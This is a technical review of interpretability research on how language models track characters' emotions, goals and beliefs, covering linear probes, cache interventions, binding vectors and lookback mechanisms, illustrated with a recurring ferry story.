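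Sofroniew and colleagues also wrote 16 scenarios in which two people feel different emotions, followed by a statement that mentions both again. When the word "her" referred back to a calm friend, the "calm" vector was weak in early layers and rose in later ones, while the other person's emotion stayed low. We would expect this pattern if the model recalls emotions when needed, using attention to retrieve the right person's emotion when the text mentions them. (*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) traces one mechanism for binding, which lets a model pick the right person.) But the model could also have held both emotions all along in some other direction and copied the relevant one into the "calm" direction when the text mentioned the friend.

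In a further experiment, the researchers generated dialogues between a human and an AI assistant, each with a randomly chosen emotion, and computed separate vectors for each party's emotion during each party's turns. The vectors for the speaker's emotion were very similar whether the speaker was the human or the assistant, and so were the vectors for the other party's emotion. But the speaker's vectors were nearly at right angles to the other party's. The pattern was the same when the researchers renamed the two parties "Person 1" and "Person 2", so the model seems to have no special direction for the assistant's own emotions.

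If Tom stays angry through a conversation with Mara, the model represents his anger along one direction while he speaks and along an unrelated one while she does. A probe trained on only one of these directions would detect his anger only during one person's turns, even though he stays angry throughout. The result also suggests that the model still represents a person's emotion to some extent while someone else is talking. However, the vectors are averages over whole turns, and Sofroniew and colleagues think the vectors for the listener's emotions partly reflect how the speaker might react to them.

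### The search for a chronic emotional state

The researchers then looked directly for a signal that reflects a character's emotion at every token, even where it doesn't matter. They generated dialogues under five conditions, each with a preamble describing a character's emotional state. The character may express that emotion, hide it, or talk about something unrelated. They trained a single linear classifier on the activations during that character's turns to distinguish 15 emotions, and tested it on a held-out tenth of the data.

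| Condition | Accuracy (chance = 0.067) |
|---|---|
| Emotion expressed naturally | 0.713 |
| Emotion hidden | 0.760 |
| Emotion unexpressed, neutral topic | 0.386 |
| Emotion unexpressed, character writes a story | 0.760 |
| Emotion unexpressed, character discusses others | 0.826 |

The neutral-topic condition is closest to the radio sentence. Its accuracy is the lowest of the five conditions but still almost six times chance. Taken alone, this would suggest continuous encoding.

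Sofroniew and colleagues did not accept this conclusion after running the classifier over a large collection of natural documents. Its activations were very weak overall, and the passages that activated it most had little discernible emotional content. The researchers suspected that the classifier had learned peculiarities of the generated dialogues. For instance, a language model told to write a jealous character may favour certain phrases even when the character is discussing the weather. The held-out dialogues would contain the same phrases, so high accuracy on them can't rule out this explanation.

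The check on natural documents is also inconclusive. A chronic signal should be active even on unemotional words, so a neutral passage among the top examples counts against one only if the earlier text didn't give anyone the emotion in question. The weak activations are harder to reconcile with a chronic signal. The experiment didn't find such a signal, but it doesn't rule one out.

The researchers leave open the possibility that the model represents a chronic state nonlinearly, or implicitly in the keys and values of earlier tokens. In a nonlinear code, no weighted sum of the activation's numbers tracks the state. For example, a model could represent sadness by making two features either both active or both inactive, and a linear probe could not distinguish this from exactly one being active.

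The model computes the keys and values at each position from the activation there, so they can't contain anything that the activation lacks. An emotion said to exist only "in the keys and values" must therefore be present in the activations at some earlier tokens, or spread over several of them, and absent from the current one.

### From a missing signal to recall

It is tempting to conclude from these results that models recall lasting states when they need them. Written out, the argument has four premises:

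1. The model keeps track of the state, since its later predictions depend on it.
2. Linear probes do not find the state at every token.
3. If the model encoded the state continuously, linear probes would find it.
4. Whatever is missing from the current activation can only come from earlier positions, through attention.

Therefore the model stores the state at earlier positions and recalls it. Sofroniew and colleagues more cautiously suggest that emotional behaviour may stay consistent because the model reactivates similar emotions at each step, perhaps with the help of attention, but they add that their methods may have missed a persistent signal.

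The evidence supports the first premise well for the people in the 16 scenarios, whose emotions return when the text mentions them. The support is weaker for a lasting emotion of the assistant, because a model could give one cheerful reply after another without tracking any mood if every question in a conversation is pleasant. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the research, reports that when Claude writes a story, the vectors follow the character's emotions and may return to Claude's own at the end. The model could be recalling Claude's earlier emotion or working out again how Claude would react.

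The second premise is only roughly true. The "really good" marriage still produced a faint signal at the words about the party, and a person's emotion can still be partly detected while someone else speaks.

The third premise is the weakest. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) studied directions that correlate with properties such as factuality. Information that a model represented as factual at the start of a conversation could be represented as non-factual by the end, and vice versa. Steering along the same direction also had very different effects at different points. A fixed probe would miss a state that was present throughout if its representation changed in this way. The changes affected information about the subject of the conversation, which includes a character's goal, and largely spared generic information. A probe that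 reads only one layer could also miss a state. In small transformers that Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained on artificial sequences, some beliefs could be read only from all layers together.

The fourth premise follows from how transformers work, but it is not enough to show that the model recalls a stored value. To use Mara's goal at "She", a model could fetch a value stored at an earlier token, or it could attend to the original words, "wants to catch the last ferry", and infer the goal again.

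Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, tested whether models update a record of where every object is as they read. Their texts describe what is in each of seven boxes, list changes such as "Put the watch into Box 1", and end with "Box 1 contains the". If a model kept such a record, the activation at the last word should reveal every object's location. In CodeLlama-13B it did not. Probes for the location of each object mentioned in the text were right less than 30% of the time, with chance at about 12%. Probes for only whether an object was in the box named at the end were right nearly 90% of the time, with chance at about 50%.

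The information about Box 1 thus became readable when the text asked about Box 1. It was harder to read at the full stop after the last change than at the final "the", so the model had apparently not prepared a summary at the full stop. Tang and colleagues also could not read a box's updated contents from the phrase that changed them. The model seems to collect the relevant changes in parallel at the end, which is closer to inferring the answer again than to fetching a stored one.

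This has a drawback when things change. To handle "Remove the jar from Box 2", the models mark the jar with a tag that makes them less likely to name it, whichever box the question concerns. If they treated an abandoned goal the same way, once Mara gave up on the ferry they might also underestimate the chance that another passenger still wants to catch it. This is speculation, and the box texts differ from stories in that they name every object explicitly, which, as Tang and colleagues point out, may reduce the need to keep a running record. Their probes were also linear, so the doubts about the third premise apply here too.

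### Storage at punctuation

A researcher who reads activations only at the ends of sentences can't distinguish continuous encoding from storage at punctuation. *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (2026) has this limitation. It uses simple stories about people carrying objects between places. A simulator labels where everyone and everything is after each sentence, and a decoder tries to recover these facts from the sentence's final activation. This can show whether a fact stays readable across unrelated sentences, as Mara's goal would need to across the radio sentence, but not whether the fact is also present in the middle of them.

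The idea that models summarise text at punctuation goes back to *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* by Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023). They gave Pythia-2.8B short texts in which one person loves parties and another hates them. Both receive an invitation to a gala, and the model has to predict whether one of them feels excited or nervous. This experiment is more relevant to goals than most work on sentiment because an attitude to parties is a lasting property of one character.

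The researchers replaced the value vectors at selected tokens with those from a text in which the attitudes were reversed. They kept the attention weights fixed, so that the model read from the same places as before. Replacing the whole phrase that states each attitude, including its comma, reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 75%. Replacing only the words reduced it by 38% and replacing only the commas by 37%, so the model got about as much of the information it used from the commas as from the words.

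Punctuation mattered more over longer distances. In a version with full stops, replacing the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of replacing the words before them. When the researchers inserted 22 irrelevant tokens after each attitude, the ratio rose to 1.15. If this held for the much longer gaps in stories, full stops would be a good place to look for a character's goal.

However, models differ in how much they rely on punctuation. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) trained three models to answer questions about short sets of facts and rules. In one test they zeroed the activations at full stops and question marks, and in another they zeroed all the other activations. The punctuation tokens were both necessary and sufficient for good answers in five of 12 layers in GPT-2, one of 24 in a DeepSeek model and none in Gemma. Some of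 the effect in GPT-2 came from the question mark, which ends the prompt in their example, so that part may reflect where the model forms its answer more than where it stores facts.

Punctuation plays a larger role by a different measure. In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) trained a network to reconstruct the preceding text from a single token's activations. The reconstructions were best from punctuation and determiners such as "the", and worst from nouns, in all the model families they examined. This may be because a noun's activations have to represent the noun itself, which leaves less room for context. The measure treats all preceding text alike, so it doesn't show whether the activations contain a particular fact, such as a character's goal.

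Razzhigaev and colleagues also deleted such words from test questions. On a test that hides facts in texts of up to 4,000 tokens, Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 0.388 to 0.359 without punctuation and to 0.331 without common function words, but was 0.389 without articles. Deletion removes tokens where the model could store information, but a passage without "and" or "in" is also harder to understand. Deletion is therefore weaker evidence than replacing the activations at a comma that stays in the text.

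Other results also distinguish punctuation from function words. *What Layers When* (2025) trained models with gates that learn which computations to skip. The gates assigned high importance to punctuation in all layers, but less to articles, pronouns and prepositions than to nouns and other content words. *Memory Retrieval and Consolidation in Large Language Models through Function Tokens* (2025) proposes that function words activate the features in the context that are most useful for predicting the next token. If so, their activations would be rich in context because the model retrieves information there, whether or not it stores any for later.

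Punctuation also affects how much earlier text influences a prediction. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Information Integration in Large Language Models is Gated by Linguistic Structural Markers*, compared the predictions of GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-1.5B from 100 words of text with their predictions from only the last few words. The difference dropped sharply once those last few words covered the whole current sentence. When the researchers removed the punctuation mark before that sentence, the drop nearly disappeared. This result is equally consistent with a model that stores each sentence's information at its full stop and one that uses the full stop only as a sign that a new sentence is starting. The experiment measured only outputs, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

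### From emotions to goals

There is good reason to expect goals to behave like emotions, since both belong to a particular character and are useful mainly when the text returns to that character. An emotion affects the tone of almost everything a character says, while a goal matters mainly when the character acts or decides. If a model does not keep emotions active at every token, it should be even less likely to keep goals active. Sofroniew and colleagues expect many of their findings to apply to other concepts, though they do not mention goals.

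But goals also matter in sentences that don't mention the character. "The ferry is cancelled" is bad news only in a story where someone wants to catch it, so a model that kept Mara's goal active would be better prepared for it. Goals are more varied than emotions. There are only a few hundred common words for emotions, so a model can have a direction for each. "Catch the last ferry" combines an action with an object, and models probably have no single direction for it. A failed search for a linear goal signal would therefore be even weaker evidence of absence than the failed search for a chronic emotion.

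The closest evidence about goals concerns a model's own plans. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, describe an experiment by Jack Lindsey and colleagues in which Claude had to complete a rhyming couplet. A feature for "rabbit", the last word of the second line, became active at the line break, before the model had written any of that line. Attention then carried the plan forward, influencing the words that led up to the rhyme. This resembles storage at punctuation, but the plan lasted only one line and was relevant to most of the words in it.

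*Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026) studies agents that alternate between reasoning and searching for information during longer tasks. At the start of each reasoning step, about 10% of the agents' attention went to the latest search result, 1.7% to the one before, and around 0.7% to each older one. Attention was higher again for the very beginning of the task, where the agent had written its plan. The agents thus appear to reread the plan when they decide what to do next, as we would expect if they recall it when needed. However, attention weights show only which text a model attends to, and the measurements cover only the first token of each step. An agent that also kept its plan active continuously might produce the same pattern.

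None of these studies measured how a model represents a character's goal, but their results suggest that the model is more likely to recall the goal when needed than to keep it strongly active at every token. A weak signal of the goal may still be present throughout.

### Changing the cache and blocking attention

Interventions on the paths between tokens can separate the two forms more directly than probes can. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression*, studied personas, which persist over a conversation much as goals do. While Llama-3.1-8B played a terse nurse, the researchers replaced layers of its key-value cache with those from a run in which it played an anxious programming student. Replacing layers 9 to 20 produced 15.5 of the student's typical expressions per 100 words and kept the text reasonably varied,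 while replacing layers 1 to 8 produced none.

The borrowed cache also contained words that the student persona had generated, so the copied text may explain part of the effect. In a control with identical words in both runs, the swap still moved the model's internal state towards the student. The experiments were small, with one pair of personas and ten short replies per condition, but they support the view that the cache carries a persistent character trait.

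Sun and colleagues also added a persona vector to the activations at a single late layer, layer 28, at every step. The effect did not build up, and they describe the model as pushing back against it. The architecture offers a simpler explanation. Layer 28 receives information from earlier positions only through what lower layers computed there, and adding a vector at layer 28 does not change those computations. The vector can therefore affect layer 28 at the next token only by changing which word the model writes. Recall is limited in the same way, so layer 20 can retrieve Mara's goal from "ferry" only if the activations at that word already contained the goal by the end of layer 19.

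Blocking attention is an even cleaner test. *All for One* (2025), a study of mental arithmetic in language models, developed two ways to do this. The first prevents a token from taking in information about the rest of the input during the early layers. The second, attention-based peeking, limits which earlier positions each token can attend to at chosen layers. The study found that models do the calculation at the last token, using information transferred from the other tokens.

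The same approach would work for the ferry story. Suppose that from "She" onwards, the last sentence can attend only to itself and the radio sentence. If the model still predicts what someone trying to catch a ferry would do, the radio sentence must have carried the goal. If the predictions no longer reflect the goal, but do again when the model can also attend to the first sentence, the model was recalling or inferring the goal from that sentence. Letting the last sentence attend only to itself and the earlier full stops would test whether the model stores the goal at punctuation.

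The first token of the input has to stay visible, because *All for One* reports that blocking attention to it ruins a model's performance in any case. The experiment also needs to check whether the model can still name Mara. A model that can attend only to the radio sentence may fail to link "She" to Mara, and it would then lose her goal for that reason.

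## How a model attaches a goal to a particular character

By the third sentence of the ferry story, Mara wants to leave and Tom wants her to stay. Suppose that a researcher finds one direction in a model's activations that means "wants to leave" and another that means "wants someone to stay". Both would be active for this story, and both would be just as active if Tom wanted to catch the ferry and Mara hid his keys. If the model simply added up everything it knew about the scene, it would get

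$$f(\text{Mara}) + f(\text{Tom}) + f(\text{leave}) + f(\text{stay})$$

in both cases, where $f$ gives the direction for each concept. A signal of this kind is good enough for a topic, because a passage usually has one topic at a time and the topic belongs to nobody in particular. It can't represent two people with opposed goals.

If Mara wants to leave and Tom wants to stay, binding is the link between each character and their goal. A probe can detect that a concept is present without any information about binding, but a model needs the binding to answer "What does Tom want?" A transformer has a separate activation for each token, so in principle it could assign each goal to the closest name. That would fail for "Mara and Tom want to leave and to stay, respectively", where "leave" is closer to Tom's name than to Mara's.

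### Beakers, boxes and rooms

The first studies of this kind were about the states of objects. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, studied two older transformers, BART and T5. Some of their texts list the contents of several beakers and then describe changes to them. To read a beaker's final contents, the probe averaged the activations at the words that introduced that beaker. This could work because the encoders of BART and T5 let early words attend to later ones. The models discussed so far attend only to earlier positions, so the activation at Tom's name can't contain anything the text reveals about him afterwards.

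In 2023 Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster tested whether models could answer questions about such changes. The box texts in the previous section come from their task, which includes up to 12 changes per text. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) explains that researchers score untouched boxes separately because a model can get those right by copying the first sentence.

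Early results suggested that only fairly large models with a lot of training on code could do the box task. But *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) used more natural narratives and found the ability in models with fewer than a billion parameters, while people were far from perfect at it. Tests with boxes may therefore underestimate how well models keep track of characters in stories.

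*Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* examined a language model's activations on stories about four people, three objects and six rooms. A small network given only the activation at the end of the current sentence located people correctly 50.9% of the time. When the decoder also modelled how each sentence changes the situation, accuracy rose to 98.7%. The activation at the end of a sentence therefore seems to contain what that sentence changed, and for whom. The decoder carries unchanged facts forward itself, so its high score is not evidence that the language model has everyone's location available at every sentence.

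### Binding vectors

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, looked for the link itself. They gave LLaMA-30B short texts in which, for example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and asked which city each person lives in. They proposed that the model gives both members of a pair the same abstract label and adds this label to their activations as a vector. For pair number $k$,

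$$z_{\text{name}} = f_E(\text{name}) + b_E(k), \qquad z_{\text{value}} = f_A(\text{value}) + b_A(k).$$

The $f$ terms represent the content, such as "Bob" or "Thailand", and the $b$ terms are the binding vectors. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the value whose binding vector matches his.

If this is right, a researcher should be able to exchange two characters' goals without changing a word. Let Mara's pair be number 0 and Tom's number 1, and let $\Delta = b_A(1) - b_A(0)$. Then

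$$z_{\text{leave}} + \Delta = f_A(\text{leave}) + b_A(1), \qquad z_{\text{stay}} - \Delta = f_A(\text{stay}) + b_A(0).$$

Both goals keep their content, but leaving now has Tom's label and staying has Mara's.

Feng and Steinhardt made this swap with countries. They estimated $\Delta$ by averaging the difference between the activations at the second and first countries over 500 samples, so that the effects of particular countries cancelled out. They also swapped the labels on the names alone, and then on the names and countries together, which should restore the original pairs.

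| Labels swapped | Question about first person | Question about second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Names | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Countries and names | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Countries, using random vectors of the same length | 0.98 | 1.00 |

*Accuracy, counting an answer as right if it agrees with the original text.*

When the researchers altered the position information so that the two people appeared to have swapped places, the answers hardly changed, so nearness doesn't explain these results.

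Binding vectors from one task also work in others. In texts with three pairs, the researchers replaced the labels with labels from a different task. Chance accuracy was 33%, and the task's own labels gave 88%. Labels from texts that list all the names before any of the countries gave 87%, and labels from texts about fruit gave 80%. Labels from a task whose values were several tokens long gave only 47%. A goal such as "catch the last ferry" is also several tokens long, so binding vectors may work less well for goals than for countries. Feng and Steinhardt also found one question-answering task in which the model used a different mechanism.

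### From binding vectors to statements about people

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, used binding to read complete statements, such as "Carol lives in Italy", from a model's activations. Their method first applies linear probes to every token to detect names, countries, occupations and foods. It then scores how strongly each country, occupation or food is bound to each name.

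For the score, they looked for a matrix $H$ such that $b_E(k)^\top H\, b_A(k')$ is large only when $k = k'$. They took a text with two pairs and moved the binding vectors to their midpoint, which left the model guessing between the two answers. Next they shifted the activation at one name by $x$ and at its value by $y$, with opposite shifts for the other pair, and measured $F(x, y)$, the average probability of the right answers. The link returns only if $x$ and $y$ match, so the second derivative

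$$H = \nabla_x \nabla_y F(x, y)$$

identifies the directions that the model treats as matching. The 50 strongest directions, out of 5,120 dimensions, were enough to swap the bindings of names or values. The finished probe gives each value to the name with the highest score.

Researchers trained probes for Tulu-2-13B, a version of Llama 2, on simple template sentences with six facts about two people. They then tested them on short stories containing such facts and on Spanish translations.

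| Test texts | Probe gets all six facts right | Model gets all six right when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Templates | 97% | 100% |
| Short stories | 55% | 93% |
| Spanish translations | 26% | 40% |

Requiring all six facts to be right understates the probe's accuracy. On the stories, the overlap between its statements and the true ones was 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1. The probe never got all six facts right when 50 random directions were used in place of the binding directions.

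The probes were more useful when the model's answers were unreliable. When the model was instructed to "Always answer the opposite", it stated all six facts correctly for only 7% of the template texts, while the probes recovered all six for 98%. A similar probe might reveal what a model represents about Tom's goal even if the model's answer is misleading.

However, each of these probes chooses from a fixed list of 14 to 60 values. Such a list can easily cover countries, but not everything a character might want. In a text with three people, the score also failed to separate the second person clearly from the third. Gender stereotypes affected the binding scores too, though less than they affected the model's answers. A model might likewise attach a goal to the character who would typically have it.

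### How a model looks up a character's belief

Beliefs resemble goals more than countries of residence do, because they are states of mind and can conflict between characters. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, by Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, traces how a model finds the right character's belief. In one of the paper's stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model must identify what one of them believes a container holds, or answer "unknown" if that character couldn't have seen it being filled.

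The study focused on three models that could do this reliably. When neither character could see the other, accuracy was 95% for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, 88% for Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and 96% for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. When the text specified who could see whom, their accuracy was 92%, 97% and 91%, respectively. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored only 72% and 31% in the same two conditions, so the mechanism may not extend to the small models that researchers often use for sparse autoencoders.

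A lookback uses attention to retrieve information by its label. The model makes two copies of the label. One copy, the address, is stored at an earlier token beside the information to be retrieved, called the payload. The other copy, the pointer, is stored at a later token. Because the copies match, the query at the later token matches the key at the earlier one, and attention retrieves the payload. Llama-3-70B-Instruct answers "What does Bob believe the bottle contains?" in the following steps.

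1. The model gives each person, container and drink an ordering code, which records whether it was the first or second of its kind. Bob, the bottle and beer each get a "first" code.
2. Attention copies the codes for Bob and the bottle to the token "beer". They are the address, and beer's own ordering code is the payload.
3. The question mentions Bob and the bottle, so copies of their codes reach the last token and serve as the pointer.
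4. The pointer matches the address at "beer", and attention fetches beer's ordering code. The last token now has a code that means "the first drink" but doesn't yet have the drink itself.
5. That code serves as a second pointer, which matches the same code at "beer". Attention fetches the word, and the model answers "beer".

Prakash and colleagues tested these steps by running the model on pairs of stories, 80 for each experiment, and copying activations from one run into the other. They then checked whether the answer changed as the steps predict. In one experiment, the original answer was "coffee", the second drink in its story. The other story had different drinks, and its answer was "tea", the first drink. If the last token contains only a code for "the first drink", copying its activation into the original run should produce "beer", the first drink in the original story, which was not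 the answer in either run. Copying at layers 34 to 52 consistently had this effect. After layer 56, copying produced "tea" in all 80 cases, because by then the last token contained the word itself.

Another experiment swapped the codes at the people and containers. The swap alone had no effect, because the address and the pointer both come from those codes and changed together. When the researchers held the activations at the drinks fixed, so that only the pointer changed, the model gave the other drink.

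A character's belief can also depend on what they saw. If the text says that Bob can observe Carla, the model marks this relation at the sentence stating it, and a further lookback uses the mark to give Bob access to Carla's part of the story. The details of this step are less certain. Prakash and colleagues think the lookback retrieves Carla's ordering code, but a story with only two characters isn't enough to confirm this. They also repeated some experiments on BigToM, a set of more varied stories, and found similar effects in similar layers.

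Ordering codes alone are not enough for stories with many characters. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) gave models lists of up to 20 groups, such as a person and what they love. In nine models, retrieval by position worked well for groups near the beginning or end of the list. For groups in the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of Gemma-2-2B's behaviour and often led to a neighbouring group.

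The models also use two methods besides position. The lexical method finds the value attached to the name in the question, and the reflexive method uses a direct pointer to the answer's own token. A formula combining all three had a similarity of 0.95 to Gemma's predictions, compared with 0.44 for position alone. When the researchers put filler sentences between the groups, the lexical method weakened and the positional method became less precise, particularly for early groups. Binding may therefore become less reliable in a long story with many characters, even if it works almost perfectly for Mara and Tom.

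### What does Tom want?

If models look up goals the way they look up beliefs, a question about Tom at the end of the ferry story would trigger the steps below. The layers are those for beliefs in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, and the last column is a prediction that the experiments did not test.

| Step | Layers | Prediction for the ferry story |
|---|---|---|
| Assign ordering codes | 20–34 | Tom is the second person, and his goal is the second goal |
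| Copy the person's code to the value | 33–38 | "stay" receives Tom's code |
| Copy the code to the end of the question | by 34 | "Tom" in the question brings the same code to the last token |
| Use it to fetch the value's code | up to 52 | The last token receives the code for "second goal" |
| Use that code to fetch the content | 52–56 | The last token receives "for Mara to stay" |

On this account, the model's activations on the radio sentence needn't encode Tom's goal, because the goal remains in the key-value cache at "stay". This also fits the finding in the previous section that a person's emotion returns when the text mentions them again. Feng and colleagues found that different expressions for the same person share a binding vector, so the pronoun "she" could retrieve Mara's goal as well as her name could.

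Unlike the drinks, the phrase "wants her to stay" requires the model to represent the role each person plays, because Tom does the wanting but Mara would do the staying. A label that only groups Tom, Mara and "stay" together would not distinguish this from Mara wanting Tom to stay. Feng and colleagues say their probes would still need to include roles.

The direction of the question also affects which method a model uses. In "What does Tom want?", the answer comes after Tom's name in the story, so the lexical method can find it. In "Who wants Mara to stay?", the answer is "Tom", which comes before the goal, and that token can't contain information about words that follow it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that models rely more on the reflexive method in such cases. A researcher who tests only one kind of question could miss part of how a model binds goals to characters.

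### Senders, agents and the model's own plans

The binding experiments described so far used countries, foods, drinks and locations, and the lookback study used beliefs. Other researchers have studied intentions more directly, but not the intentions of one character among several in a story.

*They Infer What You Meant* (2026) studied how models represent what the sender of a message is trying to accomplish. For example, someone who shares their first finished creative project may not be looking for improvements, but models suggest them by default. The study found that models represent the sender's intent as a linear feature, which can be read several layers before it affects the output. Models differed in how far they acted on this intent. When a model represented the intent but didn't act on it, steering along a closely related direction changed its response. This is good evidence that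 a model can represent a goal it infers from a message. But a message has one sender, so the model doesn't need to attach the goal to one person rather than another.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tested whether an agent's activations reveal what it is about to do. A nonlinear probe, trained on activations from up to the last 12 tokens of the agent's reasoning, predicted how settled its choice of action was with a rank correlation of 0.77. A baseline that used only the length of the reasoning reached 0.64, so length may explain much of the probe's success. Replacing parts of these activations with activations from a run that favoured another action did not reliably control the choice, and neither did the other interventions. The researchers note that they changed only some layers and directions, so the activations may still affect the choice.

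A similar gap appears in research on models' plans for their own text. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) trained probes to predict which animal a model would name in its next sentence. It then replaced the activations at the last token, in every layer, with those from a prompt that led to a different animal. If the model relied on the plan at that token, it should have named the other animal. The paper says the result appears to violate its condition that a planning feature must affect the planned word. The model may have worked out the original animal again from the earlier tokens, which the experiment left unchanged.

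*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) applies this caution to stories. If a probe can predict a coming event from the activations, the model may have planned that event, or the activations may contain information that helps with the current word and also happens to predict the event. Characters' goals add a further complication because people often fail to get what they want. When Mara searches the kitchen, a model might predict that she will miss the ferry while still representing that she wants to catch it. A probe trained on what characters go on to do would fail to distinguish the goal from the predicted outcome.

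### Inferred, nested and abandoned goals

The first sentence of the ferry story states Mara's goal. Without it, a reader would have to infer the goal from her packing and her search for the keys. In the lookback experiments, the answer was always a word in the text, which attention retrieved, but no word in the text states an inferred goal. The model could infer the goal and store it at "hides her keys" or at the next full stop, or it could infer it only when a question makes it relevant.

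Inferring a goal also requires a belief. Searching the kitchen suggests that Mara wants her keys only if she thinks they might be there. For a goal $g$, a belief $b$ and an action $a$, and assuming that the goal and the belief are independent,

$$P(g \mid a) \propto P(g) \sum_b P(b)\, P(a \mid g, b).$$

If Mara had watched Tom put the keys in the garage, the same search would suggest a different goal. To infer goals well, a model therefore needs to combine each character's actions with what that character has seen, and a mistake about either would lead it to infer the wrong goal.

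*Structured Decoding of World States* has a simpler example of an inferred variable. If Mary picks up a football and walks to the garden, the football is in the garden too, although the sentence about her walk doesn't mention it. A decoder trained directly on object locations was right 51.5% of the time. Another decoder of the same type read who held each object and where each person was, then combined the two with a fixed rule, and was right 98.1% of the time. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the second decoder had different training labels and was given the rule. Still, a variable that is hard to read directly may be easy to calculate from others. This would help less with goals, because no fixed rule leads from actions to goals; Tom, for example, might have hidden the keys as a joke.

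Goals can also depend on each other. In the fourth sentence, Mara wants to find her keys so that she can catch the ferry. Finding the keys ends the first goal but not the second, while learning that the ferry is cancelled may end both. A label that marks both goals as Mara's wouldn't capture this dependence, so the model would also need a link between the goals. The binding experiments provide little evidence about such links. Most gave each person only one value of each kind. A box in Kim and Schuster's task can contain several objects, but none is there for the sake of another.

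The last difficulty is that characters drop goals. The best available evidence comes from Tang and colleagues' study of how models keep track of objects added to and removed from boxes. A model handles an added object much as it handles a box's initial contents, using the same subspaces to pass on the object's position. A model could perhaps add Mara's plan to call her aunt in the same way.

Removal is less reliable because of the tag described in the previous section, which ignores the box. Tang and colleagues tested what happens when the box matters:

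| Situation | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The text removes an object from a box that never held it | 84% | 49% |
| Two boxes hold the same kind of object, and the text removes one | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes an object and later puts it in another box | 62% | 1% |

*How often the model wrongly left the object out when asked about the box that still held it.*

The second row resembles the earlier example, in which another passenger still wants the ferry after Mara gives up. The third resembles a story in which Mara gives up and then changes her mind. If models treat goals the way they treat objects, the smaller model would often get both cases wrong, while the larger one would mainly make mistakes about the other passenger's goal.

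All of these texts state that someone removes the object, but stories often don't state that a character has given up a goal. Mara hears that the ferry is cancelled and decides to call her aunt, but the text never says that she has stopped wanting to catch it. She might hope that the ferry will run after all, or she might be asking her aunt for a lift. Without a word like "remove" to attach a tag to, the model would have to infer from her new plan that the old goal has probably lapsed. It would also have to leave Tom's goal in place, since he may still want her to stay even though the ferry is cancelled.

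## Reading a known variable with probes, lenses and text decoders

Researchers looking for a known variable, such as a passage's topic or Tom's goal, can use several methods. These differ in how much text they process at once, what kind of output they can produce and what labels they need.

| Method | Input | What it can express | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token probe | One activation | One value from a fixed list, at each token | The value at every token |
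| Averaging probe | Mean activation over a span | One value for the span | One per span, plus the span's boundaries |
| Position-weighted probe | All activations in a span | One value for the span | One per span, plus the span's boundaries |
| Jacobian lens | One activation | A ranked list of words | None |
| Text decoder | One or more activations, often with a question | A phrase or sentence, which can name a character | Usually questions with answers |
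| Switching-state model | A whole sequence of activations | One of a few states at each token, and the change points | None to fit it, some to name the states |

### Probes on one token or a span

For a variable with several possible values, the per-token probe becomes

$$p_t = \operatorname{softmax}(W x_t + b).$$

The matrix $W$ has one row per value, so a probe for goals might have rows for catching a ferry, calling a relative and staying at home. The probe requires a label at every token, including tokens such as "old" in the radio sentence, where the text gives no hint of the goal. Its output also doesn't identify which character has the goal. To link the goal to Mara, a researcher would have to add a measure of binding, as propositional probes do.

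If one label covers a whole span of text $S$, the researcher can average the activations first:

$$p_S = \operatorname{softmax}\Big(W\,\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t \in S} x_t + b\Big).$$

Or the probe can learn how much weight to give each position:

$$p_S = \operatorname{softmax}\Big(W \sum_{t \in S} \alpha_t x_t + b\Big), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{\exp(u \cdot x_t)}{\sum_{s \in S} \exp(u \cdot x_s)}.$$

Training adjusts the vector $u$ along with $W$ and $b$, and tokens whose activations point along $u$ get more weight.

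Averaging a probe's scores across tokens helps with reading a topic because it reduces noise. Suppose the score at each token is 0.5 if the variable has one value and −0.5 if it has the other, plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The researcher decides by the sign of the score. In a span of 16 tokens, the topic is travel throughout, but Mara's goal changes after the tenth token from catching the ferry to calling her aunt.

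| Tokens used | Error for the topic | Error for Mara's goal at the end |
|---|---|---|
| The last one | 31% | 31% |
| Average of all 16 | 2% | 69% |
| Average of the last six | 11% | 11% |

Averaging over all 16 tokens nearly always gives the right topic but usually the wrong goal, because the ten earlier tokens outweigh the six later ones. Real activations at neighbouring tokens are correlated, so averaging would help less with the topic than it does here.

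A position-weighted probe could do better by learning to give more weight to the tokens after "decides". It still gives one value per span, so it can't show when Mara changed her mind. High accuracy on a span is also weak evidence that the model keeps a variable active throughout. If only "ferry" carries a strong goal signal, a weighted probe can be accurate by relying on that token, and so can a probe on the plain average if the signal is strong enough.

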